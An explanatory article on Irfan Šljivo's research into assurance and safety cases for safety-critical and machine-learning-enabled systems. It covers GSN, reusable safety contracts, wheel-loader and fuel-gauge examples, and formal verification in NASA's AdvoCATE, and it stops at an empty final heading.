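# Irfan Šljivo on assurance cases for machine-learning-enabled safety-critical systems

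## What an assurance case is, and Šljivo's path to NASA Ames

Irfan Šljivo is a computer scientist who works on assurance cases for safety-critical systems at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. A system is safety-critical if its malfunction can injure or kill people, or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, car brakes and many medical devices. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a stated environment. If the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

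Engineers have decades of practice in arguing that software people wrote to meet stated requirements is safe, but far less with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network that picks out obstacles in a camera image. Šljivo's published work began with conventional software and has moved towards autonomous systems, so it can help show how much of the older practice carries over.

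NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) traces the history of safety cases to the 1990 report on the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea, which recommended them for offshore installations. The UK Ministry of Defence then wrote them into its safety requirements, and car makers, civil aviation organisations and nuclear and medical regulators also came to use them. Šljivo (2018) writes in the doctoral thesis *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* that a safety case often costs more to develop than the system it describes. The thesis cites estimates that achieving certification takes 25 to 75 per cent of development costs, and that verifying highly critical software can cost up to 1,000 dollars per line of code.

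### A small example

The thesis explains the idea with a hypothetical factory, where a single operator inserts a metal sheet into a press, lets the machine shape it into a car body part and takes the part out. Someone has to argue that the press is acceptably safe to operate at that plant. The thesis draws this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for assurance cases that came out of work at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit company.

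GSN gives each kind of statement its own shape. Arrows with solid heads link a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link it to its context. Cut down to one top claim and two subclaims, the argument for the press looks like this:

| GSN element | Shape | Text for the press |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim ("goal") | Rectangle | The press is acceptably safe to operate at this plant |
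| Context | Rounded box | The press specification, the way the operator works, the plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Address every identified operating hazard |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The factory has identified all credible hazards |
| Subclaim on hands | Rectangle | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the hazard of the plunger trapping the operator's hands |
| Subclaim on upper body | Rectangle | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the hazard of the plunger trapping the operator's upper body |
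| Evidence for hands ("solution") | Circle | Fault tree analysis |
| Evidence for upper body ("solution") | Circle | Formal verification |

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually by computer, that a model or program has a stated property. The thesis's diagram includes both as evidence, and the example here assigns one to each hazard to keep things simple.

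Drawing such a diagram means asserting that if both subclaims are true, the top claim is true. As SCSC insists, drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish its truth. The notation exposes the reasoning so that others can challenge it.

A reviewer of the press argument would probably first question the assumption that the factory found every credible hazard. The strategy of going through the hazards one at a time depends on this assumption, but nothing in the diagram supports it, because GSN defines an assumption as a deliberately unsubstantiated statement.

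The full diagram in the thesis also has a third hazard, in which the drive machinery catches the operator's hands. A hollow diamond marks the claim about this hazard, showing that its argument hasn't been developed yet. The cut-down version omits the claim, so its top claim covers a press with a known hazard that the argument doesn't address.

The evidence may be weaker than it looks. Two analyses provide less support if both start from the same flawed model of the press, a weakness that SCSC classifies as dependency. A proof about last year's version of the control software may not apply to the current one. A safety target that the press only just meets gives less assurance than one it beats by a margin, although a narrow pass under pessimistic assumptions may be more convincing than a wide pass under optimistic ones. The reviewer also has to read the documents, because a circle labelled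 "fault tree analysis" is only a reference to an analysis that may be missing, full of mistakes or produced by a tool that nobody has qualified for the job.

A reviewer can also bring in outside facts. SCSC distinguishes rebuttal, which supports the opposite conclusion, from undercutting, which breaks the step from premise to conclusion. An incident report of a crushed hand would rebut the subclaim about hands. The standard illustrates undercutting with a vehicle travelling at 80 miles per hour. The speed suggests that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but the road is private. At the press, an undercutting fact might be that a second worker sometimes reaches in to clear scrap, since the press could then be dangerous even if every analysis of the single operator were correct.

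These arguments are inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. A determined critic can always find another fact that undercuts the argument, and SCSC advises reviewers to use judgement about when to stop. Two competent people can therefore read the same assurance case and disagree about whether it is good enough, but the notation lets them point to the box they disagree about.

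### Compliance with a prescriptive standard

Software on airliners has mostly been approved by another route. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015), compliance with a guidance document called DO-178B was for about two decades the primary means of getting regulatory approval for commercial airplane software. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013.

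Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes the process in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers start from requirements and safety analyses and refine them into a specification, then a design, and finally code. At each refinement, they must show that the result traces back to the original requirements. Tests must then show that the software meets the requirements and does nothing unintended. For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Among other things, the tests must invoke every entry and exit point and produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within a decision.

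An applicant who follows DO-178C therefore knows in advance which evidence to produce. The standard's writers have largely settled among themselves why that evidence should make the software acceptable. Holloway's paper tries to recover their reasoning, which its subtitle calls the implicit assurance case in DO-178C. The NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* draws the same contrast between standards, which essentially specify only the evidence, and assurance cases, whose main novelty is the explicit argument. According to the report, this in principle lets engineers fit the assurance to a particular system and adapt faster to new techniques.

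The words "in principle" matter because civil aviation has an exemplary safety record, as Goodloe notes, and earned it largely with prescriptive processes. A fixed list of evidence is also easier to check than a custom argument, where much depends on the reader's skill. Ewen Denney, who developed AdvoCATE, NASA Ames's toolset for building assurance cases, with Ganesh Pai, told NASA that the evaluator of a safety case is a key user of such a tool and that "we don't have personal experience with that". Denney also mentioned a common complaint, unfair in Denney's view, that organisations forget about a safety case once it is approved.

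In practice the two approaches overlap. The European railway standard EN 50129 requires a safety case and defines its contents, as Šljivo points out in the thesis. In the full press diagram, one strategy addresses hazards and a second is to show that the press complies with the applicable regulations and standards. Compliance can therefore be part of an assurance case, where a reviewer can question how much support it provides.

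### Why learned components are harder

This process starts with a specification, which is hard to write for a learned component. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" when it is precise enough to separate correct from incorrect behaviour. Formally, a system S is correct if, whenever it runs with the initial conditions ψ true, it stops in a state where the requirements φ are true. Nobody knows how to write φ for a program that identifies birds in photographs. The developers may have many gigabytes of examples, but no statement of what makes something a picture of a hummingbird. Training turns those examples into numerical weights, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits any attempt to trace them to requirements. Test coverage is also uninformative, because every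 input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage.

The difficulty varies by task, however. Engineers already knew how to build aircraft collision avoidance by conventional means, so Goodloe thinks they can write actionable specifications for ACAS Xu, a system that advises manoeuvres when two aircraft come too close, and test a learned version against them. Software can also check in flight that an autopilot stays inside a defined area, whereas nobody can check in flight that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Perception tasks are the hardest cases, and engineers most want machine learning for them because they have no effective alternative.

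Regulators have so far kept learned components out of the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will initially exclude them from its top two assurance levels. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for one small neural network, which recommends cruise altitudes. Collins picked that function because little depends on it, since the network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. The evidence Collins submitted to the FAA included the network's intended operating conditions, the origin of the training data and test results for the trained model.

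A dedicated standard is in development. The draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and it too excludes the two most critical levels. The committee had about 1,800 comments on the draft to address and aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

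Engineers have no settled list of evidence to follow, so an explicit argument becomes more attractive. It at least lets them explain why a given test set or safeguard should count. A reviewer can still ask the questions from the factory floor, such as whether the test images cover the weather the aircraft will fly in, or whether the training and test data share a flaw. GSN provides a place to record the answers, but the engineer still has to find them.

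### From Sarajevo to Ames

Šljivo came to safety engineering from artificial intelligence. Akademski imenik's *Irfan Sljivo*, a profile in an online directory of academics from Bosnia and Herzegovina, lists a bachelor's and a master's degree from the University of Sarajevo. The bachelor's work was on the assignment problem, a classic operations research problem of assigning tasks to workers or machines at the lowest total cost. The master's thesis was on using multiple neural networks for voice recognition. Mälardalen University's *Irfan Sljivo (not working at IDT anymore)* dates the master's degree to 2011.

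Šljivo spent one semester of the master's course at Mälardalen University in Västerås, Sweden, and returned there as a doctoral student in 2012, changing field to safety-critical systems and joining the SYNOPSIS project. The university's *NASA recruits from MDH* describes SYNOPSIS as one of the university's first major projects on safety in embedded systems, the computers built into machines. Šljivo earned a licentiate, a Swedish research degree partway to the doctorate, in 2015 and defended the doctoral thesis in 2018. The thesis, supervised by Hans Hansson, Jan Carlson and Barbara Gallina, concerns safety contracts that let engineers reuse a component together with parts of its safety case. From 2014 to 2019 Šljivo also taught on the university's course in safety-critical systems, giving its lectures on hazard analysis and setting a new student project each year with industrial partners.

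Šljivo moved to NASA Ames in the summer of 2019. Šljivo told Mälardalen University that the job would mainly concern autonomous systems in aircraft and spacecraft, and welcomed the chance to develop tools into finished products, whereas academics usually leave the implementation to others. KBR, an engineering contractor, employs Šljivo as a computer scientist in Ames's Robust Software Engineering group, where Denney and Pai also worked for KBR. An undated profile in Akademski imenik gives this as the current position and lists model-based safety cases, the integration of formal methods into safety cases, and safety cases for autonomous systems as current research.

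Šljivo's public record consists of technical papers, tools and talks. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Irfan Sljivo*, lists 23 publications from 2012 to 2023, all with co-authors. Gallina and Hansson appear repeatedly throughout his years in Sweden, and Denney is a co-author of the 2023 paper. The subjects include car platoons, automated factories and, in a 2017 paper with Elena Lisova and Sara Afshar, assuring ethics in service systems. A search in English and Bosnian found no public statement by Šljivo on AI risk in general.

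## Reusable safety contracts and argument patterns, 2012 to 2020

Companies reuse software components from one product to the next, but often cannot reuse the evidence that those components are safe. Safety depends on the whole system, so a component that is harmless in one machine may be dangerous in another. *Facilitating Reuse of Safety Case Artefacts Using Safety Contracts* (Šljivo, 2015) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which crashed because of a software component taken from Ariane 4, where it had worked safely.

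Certification is so expensive that a manufacturer saves little by reusing code if it repeats the safety work. In the doctoral thesis, Šljivo therefore tries to make the arguments and evidence reusable along with the component. The work mostly follows ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, which uses the term "safety element out of context" for a component developed for reuse without a particular vehicle in mind. The developers have to assume facts about the future vehicle, and whoever installs the component has to check those assumptions. The standard gives little detail on how to do this, so Šljivo proposes recording the assumptions in contracts.

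### Strong and weak contracts

A safety contract is a pair C = (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. The component behaves as G describes if its environment meets A. Šljivo builds on a theory by Cimatti and colleagues, who also provide a tool, OCRA, for checking contracts. The theory defines contracts using traces, where a trace is the observable part of one run of a component. ⟦A⟧ and ⟦G⟧ are the sets of traces on which A and G are true. An environment with traces E is correct for the contract if E ⊆ ⟦A⟧. A component with traces I fulfils the contract if I ∩ ⟦A⟧ ⊆ ⟦G⟧, so the contract does not constrain the component's behaviour when A is false.

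Reusable components often have settings that change their behaviour, so one pair is rarely enough. Consider the software that moves the arm of a wheel loader to a stored position. On some loaders the position is fixed, and the component can check it internally. On others the operator can change it, and the component then depends on the rest of the machine for an accurate value. From 2013 onwards, Šljivo, Gallina, Carlson and Hansson handled such differences with two kinds of contract:

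- The assumptions of a **strong contract** must hold in every environment where anyone uses the component, so its guarantees always apply.
- The assumptions of a **weak contract** need not hold everywhere, and its guarantees apply only where they do.

Formally, an environment is correct for the component if it satisfies the assumptions of all the strong contracts. Šljivo also requires each weak contract to apply in at least one correct environment, since otherwise it would be useless.

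This flexibility causes a problem for the checking tool, OCRA, which treats every contract as binding. OCRA checks refinement, which requires that each part's assumptions follow from the other parts' contracts and the system's assumptions, and that the parts' contracts together imply the system's guarantee. If one weak contract of the arm software assumes a fixed position and another assumes an adjustable one, no loader satisfies both, so the check fails even though the component would work with either kind.

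The solution is to replace each weak contract (A, G) with (true, A ⇒ G). The new assumption, "true", holds in every environment, and the new guarantee is that if A holds, so does G. This removes the requirement on the environment. It doesn't change what the component has to do, because I ⊆ ⟦A ⇒ G⟧ is equivalent to I ∩ ⟦A⟧ ⊆ ⟦G⟧. An engineer can then join all the weak contracts into one and run the check.

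To choose the right evidence, the engineer needs to know which weak contracts apply to the particular loader, but a successful check doesn't provide this information. Šljivo and colleagues therefore extended the modelling tool CHESS to test each weak contract's assumptions separately and select the contracts whose assumptions hold. This test works only for models in which time advances in discrete steps.

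### A truck's fuel gauge

Šljivo illustrates the method with a simplified version of the fuel-level system in Scania trucks. An estimator component receives the fuel level from a sensor in the tank and the rate of fuel consumption from the engine management system. It filters these signals and calculates how much fuel is left, and the dashboard gauge displays the result.

The hazard is running out of fuel while driving. If the gauge reads too high, the engine may stop without warning, which could be catastrophic on a motorway. The safety goal is that the gauge must not show more fuel than the tank contains. Šljivo uses this goal to derive a requirement that the estimated level must not deviate by more than −5 per cent from the actual level. A more detailed requirement prescribes a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements into one estimate.

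The estimator's contract, in words, is:

- **Assumptions:** *either* the tank sensor's reading is in the correct range and within 10 per cent of the actual level, *or* the consumption signal is in the correct range and within 1 per cent of the engine's actual consumption, and the tank size is between 230 and 1,000 (presumably litres).
- **Guarantee:** the estimated level does not deviate by more than −1 per cent from the actual level.

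The guarantee is tighter than the requirement because Šljivo wants a contract to record what the component does rather than what a particular system needs. A truck maker who needed 3 per cent could use the same contract.

Two argument patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks for the details of a system, turn the contract into part of a safety case. One links the requirement to the contract, and the other supports the contract itself. Filled in for the estimator, they give these claims:

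| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The contract correctly expresses the 5 per cent requirement | An engineer's inspection |
| The contract is sufficiently complete | Evidence from outside the formal check, such as test results |
| The contract's assumptions hold in this truck | The contracts of the tank sensor and the engine management system, each with its own argument |
| The decomposition of the contract is correct | The contracts of the parts inside the estimator, such as the filter, and the refinement check |

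OCRA can help with the last two claims, because they concern how contracts fit together. But it checks a model, so a contract can pass every check even if the real component behaves differently. Šljivo therefore does not accept a verified contract as sufficient assurance. The engineer must also argue that the contract describes the component properly and that the supporting contracts are trustworthy.

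The completeness claim is that the contract is acceptably unlikely to lack a property it needs to be valid. Such a property is easy to miss, as the estimator's contract shows. Suppose the consumption signal fails and the tank sensor always reads 8 per cent too high. The assumptions still hold, since the error is below 10 per cent. Yet a filter that receives only this signal can't detect a constant error, so it can't deliver an estimate within 1 per cent. The contract would need a further assumption, for example that the sensor's errors average out. Šljivo also notes that the engine's status signal should be no more than 0.3 seconds old, which the contract doesn't mention either. The example is informal, but an engineer could make the same kind of mistake in a formal contract.

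A reviewer would also question whether the contract expresses the right requirement. Šljivo doesn't define the minus sign in the two limits. Since the hazard is an overestimate, −5 per cent presumably means 5 per cent too high, but an engineer could easily read it as 5 per cent too low. If it means too high, the requirement tolerates a small overestimate, whereas the safety goal forbids any. Someone has to justify that difference, for instance by citing a fuel reserve that the gauge does not count.

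None of this depends on how engineers built the component, and Šljivo mentions a computer vision system as a possible safety element out of context. With a neural network, however, completeness would be much harder to argue, because the assumptions would have to cover everything in a scene that might mislead the network. The guarantee is also subject to the specification problem Goodloe described. A contract could still record the conditions under which the developers tested the network, so that an integrator can see whether the new vehicle will stay within them.

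### Two studies on wheel loaders

Šljivo and colleagues also automated filling in the patterns. The engineer attaches requirements, explanatory notes and evidence to each contract in the system model. For each contract that holds in the system, the tool creates the main claim and its subclaims, adds the notes and evidence, and inserts pointers to the arguments for other components. Šljivo tested the approach in two case studies on the arm software, using a system based on a demonstrator from Volvo Construction Equipment. The main hazards were unintended arm movement and a leak of high-pressure hydraulic oil, which can form a flammable mist.

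The aim of the first study was to find out whether contracts can identify the evidence that matters for a particular machine. The researchers wrote six safety requirements for the arm software and covered them with three strong and three weak contracts. One strong contract assumes a speed limit of at most 20 km/h and guarantees that automatic positioning switches off above the limit. Another guarantees that it switches off if the movement takes too long, which may indicate a leak. A weak contract concerns accuracy. It guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians of the stored position, provided that the angle sensor, the hydraulics and the stored value are accurate enough. They then reused the software on two loaders from the same product line:

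| | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Closed construction sites | Often outside construction sites |
| Time to raise the arm fully | About 10 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Speed limit for automatic positioning | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Accuracy contract applies | No | Yes |
| Requirements in the safety argument | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On the giant loader, stopping the arm precisely affects quality but not safety, so the argument leaves out the accuracy requirement and its evidence. The small loader works in less controlled surroundings and needs the precision. It has a better angle sensor, and an error-detecting code protects the stored position. The assumed errors of the sensor, the hydraulics and the software's own command add up to exactly 0.04 radians, which leaves no margin. The part of the argument covering the strong contracts is the same for both machines.

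Šljivo concludes that the contracts can help identify the relevant evidence, but the study has considerable limits. The researchers had no access to the implementation and worked from specifications. They also defined the component and the two target machines at the same time, so the assumptions fitted the machines better than they would in practice. The arguments cite unit tests as evidence, but the researchers checked only whether the right references ended up in the right argument, not whether the tests were any good.

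The second study, which also builds on work with Stefano Puri of the Italian company Intecs, dealt with failure analysis. Engineers can write a set of rules describing how a component reacts to faulty inputs. Under one rule for the arm software, for example, a missing speed signal causes no failure in the output because the component switches itself off. The researchers translated such rules into contracts. A rule that describes how the component stops a failure becomes a strong contract, while one that describes how a failure passes through becomes a weak contract, with the assumption that the failure does not reach the component.

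The wheel loader showed that it is unrealistic to assume that the component's analysis and the system's analysis cover the same failures, an assumption the researchers had made in an earlier, simpler example. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so engineers inevitably leave some failures out. The analysis of the arm software, for instance, covered operator requests that went missing or arrived by mistake, but not requests that carried a wrong value.

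The researchers therefore added a strong contract that lists the failures the analysis covers. The integrator can reuse the analysis and its evidence if the contract holds. If a new machine can produce other failures, the contract does not hold, and the integrator has to extend the analysis or block those failures before they reach the component. This seems to be the most useful result of the two studies, because it reveals gaps in old evidence before anyone relies on it.

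The contracts are only as good as the failure rules, which engineers write largely by hand. The researchers did not have the code, so they could not fully establish that the rules were correct and complete. The study covered part of a single controller, and Šljivo warns against generalising from it to all kinds of reuse. Neither study measured how much time or money the method saves, although cost was the reason for developing it.

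### Does automation weaken the argument?

Critics say that automating safety arguments is dangerous because writing an argument makes engineers think. An engineer who has to explain why a test supports a claim may notice that it doesn't, whereas a tool will place the test under the claim anyway. Other critics object to writing the arguments entirely by hand, because engineers could spend that time on further safety analysis.

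Šljivo takes a middle position in which part of the thinking moves to the system engineer, who writes the contract and knows why it should hold. The safety engineer reviews whether the contract fits the requirement and whether the evidence is convincing. The tool produces only fragments, and people still have to adapt them and build the overall argument.

This reply is reasonable if the review is thorough, but the case studies did not test how well people review generated arguments. One of the wheel-loader diagrams suggests that such review is needed. It links the contract about slow arm movements to the requirement about erroneous inputs, while a table in the thesis links it to the requirement about operating time. The diagram looks just as orderly with the wrong link, whether the tool or a person made the mistake.

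Šljivo's tool fills fixed templates from a model, so it cannot make up a claim as a language model can. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on language models and concluded that none had shown that the tools are effective. They also warned that supervising a machine's output is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people supervise it.

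### Reusing designs

Engineers reuse designs as well as components. A design pattern documents a common solution to a recurring design problem. In *Guiding assurance of architectural design patterns for critical applications* (2020), Šljivo, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues examined design patterns for safety- or security-critical systems. Such systems often need specific assurance that they are adequate for a given environment, and Šljivo and his colleagues apply this requirement to reused designs as they would to any other reused knowledge.

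The small wheel loader has two angle sensors and a monitor that compares their readings with each other and with earlier ones. Duplicating a sensor is a standard solution, but it helps only under certain conditions. If one sensor fails, the monitor can pass on the other's reading. If it detects failures in both, it passes on nothing, and the rest of the system has to operate without a reading. If both sensors drift slowly in the same direction, the monitor may not detect it. An engineer who chooses this design therefore relies on assumptions, as does one who installs a reusable component, and a contract is a natural place to record them.

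### Contracts that need checking in operation

Engineers can validate all the contracts described so far before the system goes into use, but this isn't possible for every system. In a platoon, for example, several vehicles drive in a coordinated group and exchange data by radio. Vehicles join and leave, and the quality of the radio link varies, so no one can examine every situation in advance.

Šljivo proposes tagging the contracts that engineers cannot fully validate at design time. The assurance case then has a static part for the ordinary contracts and a dynamic part for the tagged ones. In each vehicle, a program called the runtime manager checks the tagged contracts during operation and collects evidence about them. The managers in different vehicles also coordinate, since the state of the whole platoon matters as well as that of each vehicle.

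Šljivo wrote three papers on platoons and other cooperating vehicles in 2017, with different co-authors, according to Mälardalen University's publication list. One, written with Gallina and Bernhard Kaiser, is about "degradation cascades", in which a platoon falls back step by step to more limited modes. Each mode has its own contract. When the assumptions of the current contract no longer hold, the runtime manager can detect that the vehicle may need to change mode. For instance, a car that loses its radio link might have to switch to a mode with a longer gap to the car in front.

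In 2018, Šljivo described this as work in progress, with promising first results and an evaluation on industrial vehicles still to come. The runtime manager can check an assumption only if the vehicle can measure whether it holds. It is much harder to measure whether a camera image resembles a network's training images than to measure the age of a radio message.

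## Formal verification as evidence in AdvoCATE, 2021 to 2023

When Šljivo arrived at NASA Ames in 2019, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai had already spent years developing AdvoCATE, the Assurance Case Automation Toolset. They had written safety cases for unmanned aircraft and found it a lot of work. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai (2018) mention one partial argument for such an aircraft with more than 500 elements. With most existing tools, engineers had to copy and paste argument patterns and fill them in by hand. NASA's undated description of the toolset, *AdvoCATE*, lists ten contributors, including Denney, Pai and Jonathan Menzies but not Šljivo. Šljivo's papers mainly connect AdvoCATE to formal verification and, later, to systems in operation.

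### AdvoCATE's method

The engineers first describe the system's physical parts and functions, and how each can fail. They then analyse the hazards and record each one in a hazard log with its causes, consequences, severity and likelihood. Each hazard has a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The controls, safeguards that prevent the hazard or limit its consequences, sit between them.

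One hazard can cause another, so the bow-ties connect. Together they form the safety architecture, which AdvoCATE uses to estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are applied. The estimate depends on each control's integrity, or how reliably it works. As Šljivo, Mavridou and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, a control with high integrity lowers the residual risk by making the consequence less likely. As a simplified example, suppose a fault occurs in one mission out of 100 and always causes an accident unless a control stops it. If the control works nine times out of ten, accidents fall to one mission in 1,000. Someone still has to justify the assumption that the control works nine times out of ten.

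The last two steps are to collect the evidence and to build the argument in GSN. The work divides roughly as follows:

| Step | AdvoCATE's part | The engineers' part |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Stores it and links it to later steps | Decide how each part and function can fail |
| Hazard log | Keeps the records consistent | Identify the hazards and judge their severity |
| Bow-tie diagrams | Draws them from the log | Choose the controls |
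| Safety architecture | Combines the diagrams and calculates residual risk | Estimate the integrity of the controls |
| Evidence | Imports some results from other tools | Judge whether the evidence is relevant and trustworthy |
| Argument | Fills in patterns and generates a skeleton | Choose the patterns, extend the skeleton and review the reasoning |

AdvoCATE stores an argument as a graph of labelled, linked nodes, so it can check that no claim supports itself in a circle and that every claim leads to evidence. But the claims are in ordinary English, and the software can't check whether they are true. Some computer scientists want to formalise the arguments as well. Engineers can sometimes prove that code matches a formal specification, but Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalising the arguments would improve them or be worth the cost.

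### An inspection rover

In 2021, Šljivo and six colleagues from NASA Ames and universities in Britain and Ireland used AdvoCATE to bring proofs from different tools into one safety case. Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, designed an imaginary rover that explores a square indoor grid. It has to visit the hot spots, avoid obstacles and recharge when necessary. The researchers identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 requirements. Three of these apply to the whole system:

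- **R1:** the rover does not run out of battery.
- **R2:** the rover does not collide with an obstacle.
- **R3:** the rover visits every hot spot it can reach.

R1 comes from the hazard of running out of battery, which can lead to losing the rover. One control is to fix the position of the charging station in advance, so that the software can always calculate whether the rover has enough charge to get there. Another is to abort the mission and return if the battery drains in a way that violates the design's assumptions.

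The researchers then rewrote R1 for FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. FRET accepts a restricted form of English with up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. R1 became "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0". FRET translated this into H(battery > 0), a formula in temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. H stands for "historically", so the formula means the charge has been above zero at every step so far.

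Another tool turned the formula into a contract for Kind2, a model checker. Kind2 tries to prove that a model of the system always has a given property, and can produce a counterexample if the property fails. The researchers had drawn the design in Simulink, a common engineering program, and a tool called CoCoSim translated it into a language Kind2 accepts. In this design, the rover recharges if it has too little charge to reach its next destination and then the charging station. Kind2 proved R1 in less than 20 seconds, using only the contracts of the battery monitor and of the interface that carries out the rover's plans.

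In the safety case, the proof supports R1 together with four further claims:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The formal requirement correctly expresses the English one | Manual review of the FRET sentence, and automated checks of FRET's translation |
| CoCoSim's results are trustworthy | An argument that its translations and the external tools it uses are correct |
| The different versions of the design agree | Manual review wherever no automatic check was available |
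| The result for R1 is valid | An account of the assumptions and of the properties required of other components |

The other requirements were harder to prove. Seven of the 28 needed statements about all cells or hot spots, which FRET could not express directly, so the researchers used placeholders. They managed to formalise all 28 but not to verify them all:

| Requirement | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
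| R1, battery | Kind2, navigation system | Proved |
| R3, visit all hot spots | Kind2, navigation system | Proved for grids of 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 cells, timed out on larger ones |
| Choose the hottest unvisited spot | Kind2, simple version of the component that selects destinations | Proved for grids up to 4 × 4 |
| R2, collisions | Kind2, navigation system | Not proved |
| Six planning requirements, including that no path crosses an obstacle | Event-B, planning component | Proved without fixing the grid size |

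A poster by Bourbouh and colleagues shows how quickly checking time grew with the number of cells. R3 took 9.08 hours on 16 cells and had not finished after two days on 25, whereas R1 took 4.3 seconds on 25. To check R3, Kind2 had to follow a loop between components through many steps. Event-B avoids this growth because its users describe a system with sets and prove general statements about them. Its tool proved most of the statements automatically, and the researchers guided it through the rest. Event-B also requires a separate model of the planner, which someone has to keep consistent with the Simulink design.

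The tools also influenced the design. For example, the researchers replaced pairs of coordinates with single cell numbers, which were easier to reason about. They recommend choosing verification tools early so that engineers can design the system to suit them. The safety case was only an interim version because the rover had not been fully implemented.

### Why a proof needs an argument

Denney and Pai had worked on this problem before Šljivo joined them. In many assurance cases, engineers cited only the result of a formal tool. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification* (2013), they called this "black-box evidence", because a reviewer could not see why the tool deserved trust or whether its result suited the claim. Their example is a claim that an unmanned aircraft's autopilot correctly calculates a control signal for the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that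 make an aircraft roll. An engineer restates the claim for a code-analysis tool, which breaks it into smaller conditions and sends them to theorem provers. AdvoCATE turns the output into an argument, so a reviewer can trace the claim to the individual proofs.

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a general pattern for formal evidence that requires three claims. The model must be a valid description of the system, the formal requirement must correctly express the original, and the model must satisfy the formal requirement. A verifier establishes only the third claim, and only if it works correctly, so a proof supports a safety claim only with a further argument for the other two claims and for the verifier's correctness.

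The rover can be used to test this, since each part of the argument can fail while the proof remains valid. For example, the requirement might be wrong. In one English requirement, the rover must choose the charging station "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The FRET version begins with "if recharge", which applies only at the moment the flag changes from false to true. If the rover chose the charging station at that moment but changed its destination one step later, with the flag still on, it would satisfy the formal requirement, although many readers would think it had broken the English one. FRET's explanations and simulator can reveal the difference, but a person has to decide which meaning is right.

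The model could also be wrong. A worn battery might lose charge faster than the model assumes, so the real rover could stop even though its charge never reaches zero in the model. Errors can also enter through the tools. Bourbouh and colleagues had to edit some generated contracts by hand because FRET did not support certain data types. Their paper also prints the contract for R1 under the label "R1.2", which belongs to the charging-station requirement. This may just be a slip in the paper, but a similar mistake in a safety case could attach a proof to the wrong claim.

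Formal verification can be useful without this supporting argument. If Kind2 finds a counterexample, engineers can test it on the system and fix the fault if it is real. Bourbouh and colleagues also found that writing requirements formally exposed questions that were not apparent in the English versions. Engineers need the full argument when they want to use a successful proof as evidence that the system is safe.

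### A contract for the verification tool

The safety and verification experts had to work closely together to combine the rover proofs, and Bourbouh and colleagues admit that much of this work was ad hoc. In 2023, Šljivo, Denney and Menzies proposed a more systematic method, partly to help engineers who are not experts in a particular verification tool.

In their method, engineers write a description of the tool that lists its inputs and outputs, the assumptions about the inputs and the guarantees about the outputs. The description is much like the safety contracts in Šljivo's doctoral work, except that the component is now a verification tool. It has blanks for the inputs and outputs of each use. Engineers can consult it before running the tool and use it afterwards to check that they met the assumptions and that the guarantees hold.

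The description is used in a generic argument pattern for tool assurance. Engineers adapt the pattern to a tool, and software fills it in each time they use that tool. The pattern has a place for each of the doubts about a proof. The model and the formal requirement are inputs to a verifier, so doubts about them belong with the assumptions about inputs. For example, if a verifier accepted only certain types of neural network, giving it another type would violate an assumption, and the result would not count as evidence. Doubts about the tool concern whether it delivers its guarantees.

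The method can reveal a missing check, but it can't supply the evidence. An engineer might record the assumption that the model matches the aircraft, but a reviewer would still ask for evidence that it does. The description of the tool could also be incomplete, like the fuel gauge contract that failed to rule out a constant sensor error.

Šljivo, Denney and Menzies demonstrated the method on two verification tools, which they applied to neural networks for aircraft. The examples probably came from two earlier studies of Boeing systems, which they cite. In one of these studies, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used a verifier called Venus on two systems based on neural networks. Venus either identifies conditions under which a system can operate safely or produces a counterexample.

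The other study is about steering an aircraft on the ground with a neural network that tracks the runway centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a toolkit called VerifAI to look for failures, diagnose them and retrain the network. A search for failures gives weaker evidence than a proof, because a search that finds nothing may have missed a situation in which the network fails. A careful description of the tool's guarantees would make this difference clear to a reviewer.

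### What this means for a learned component

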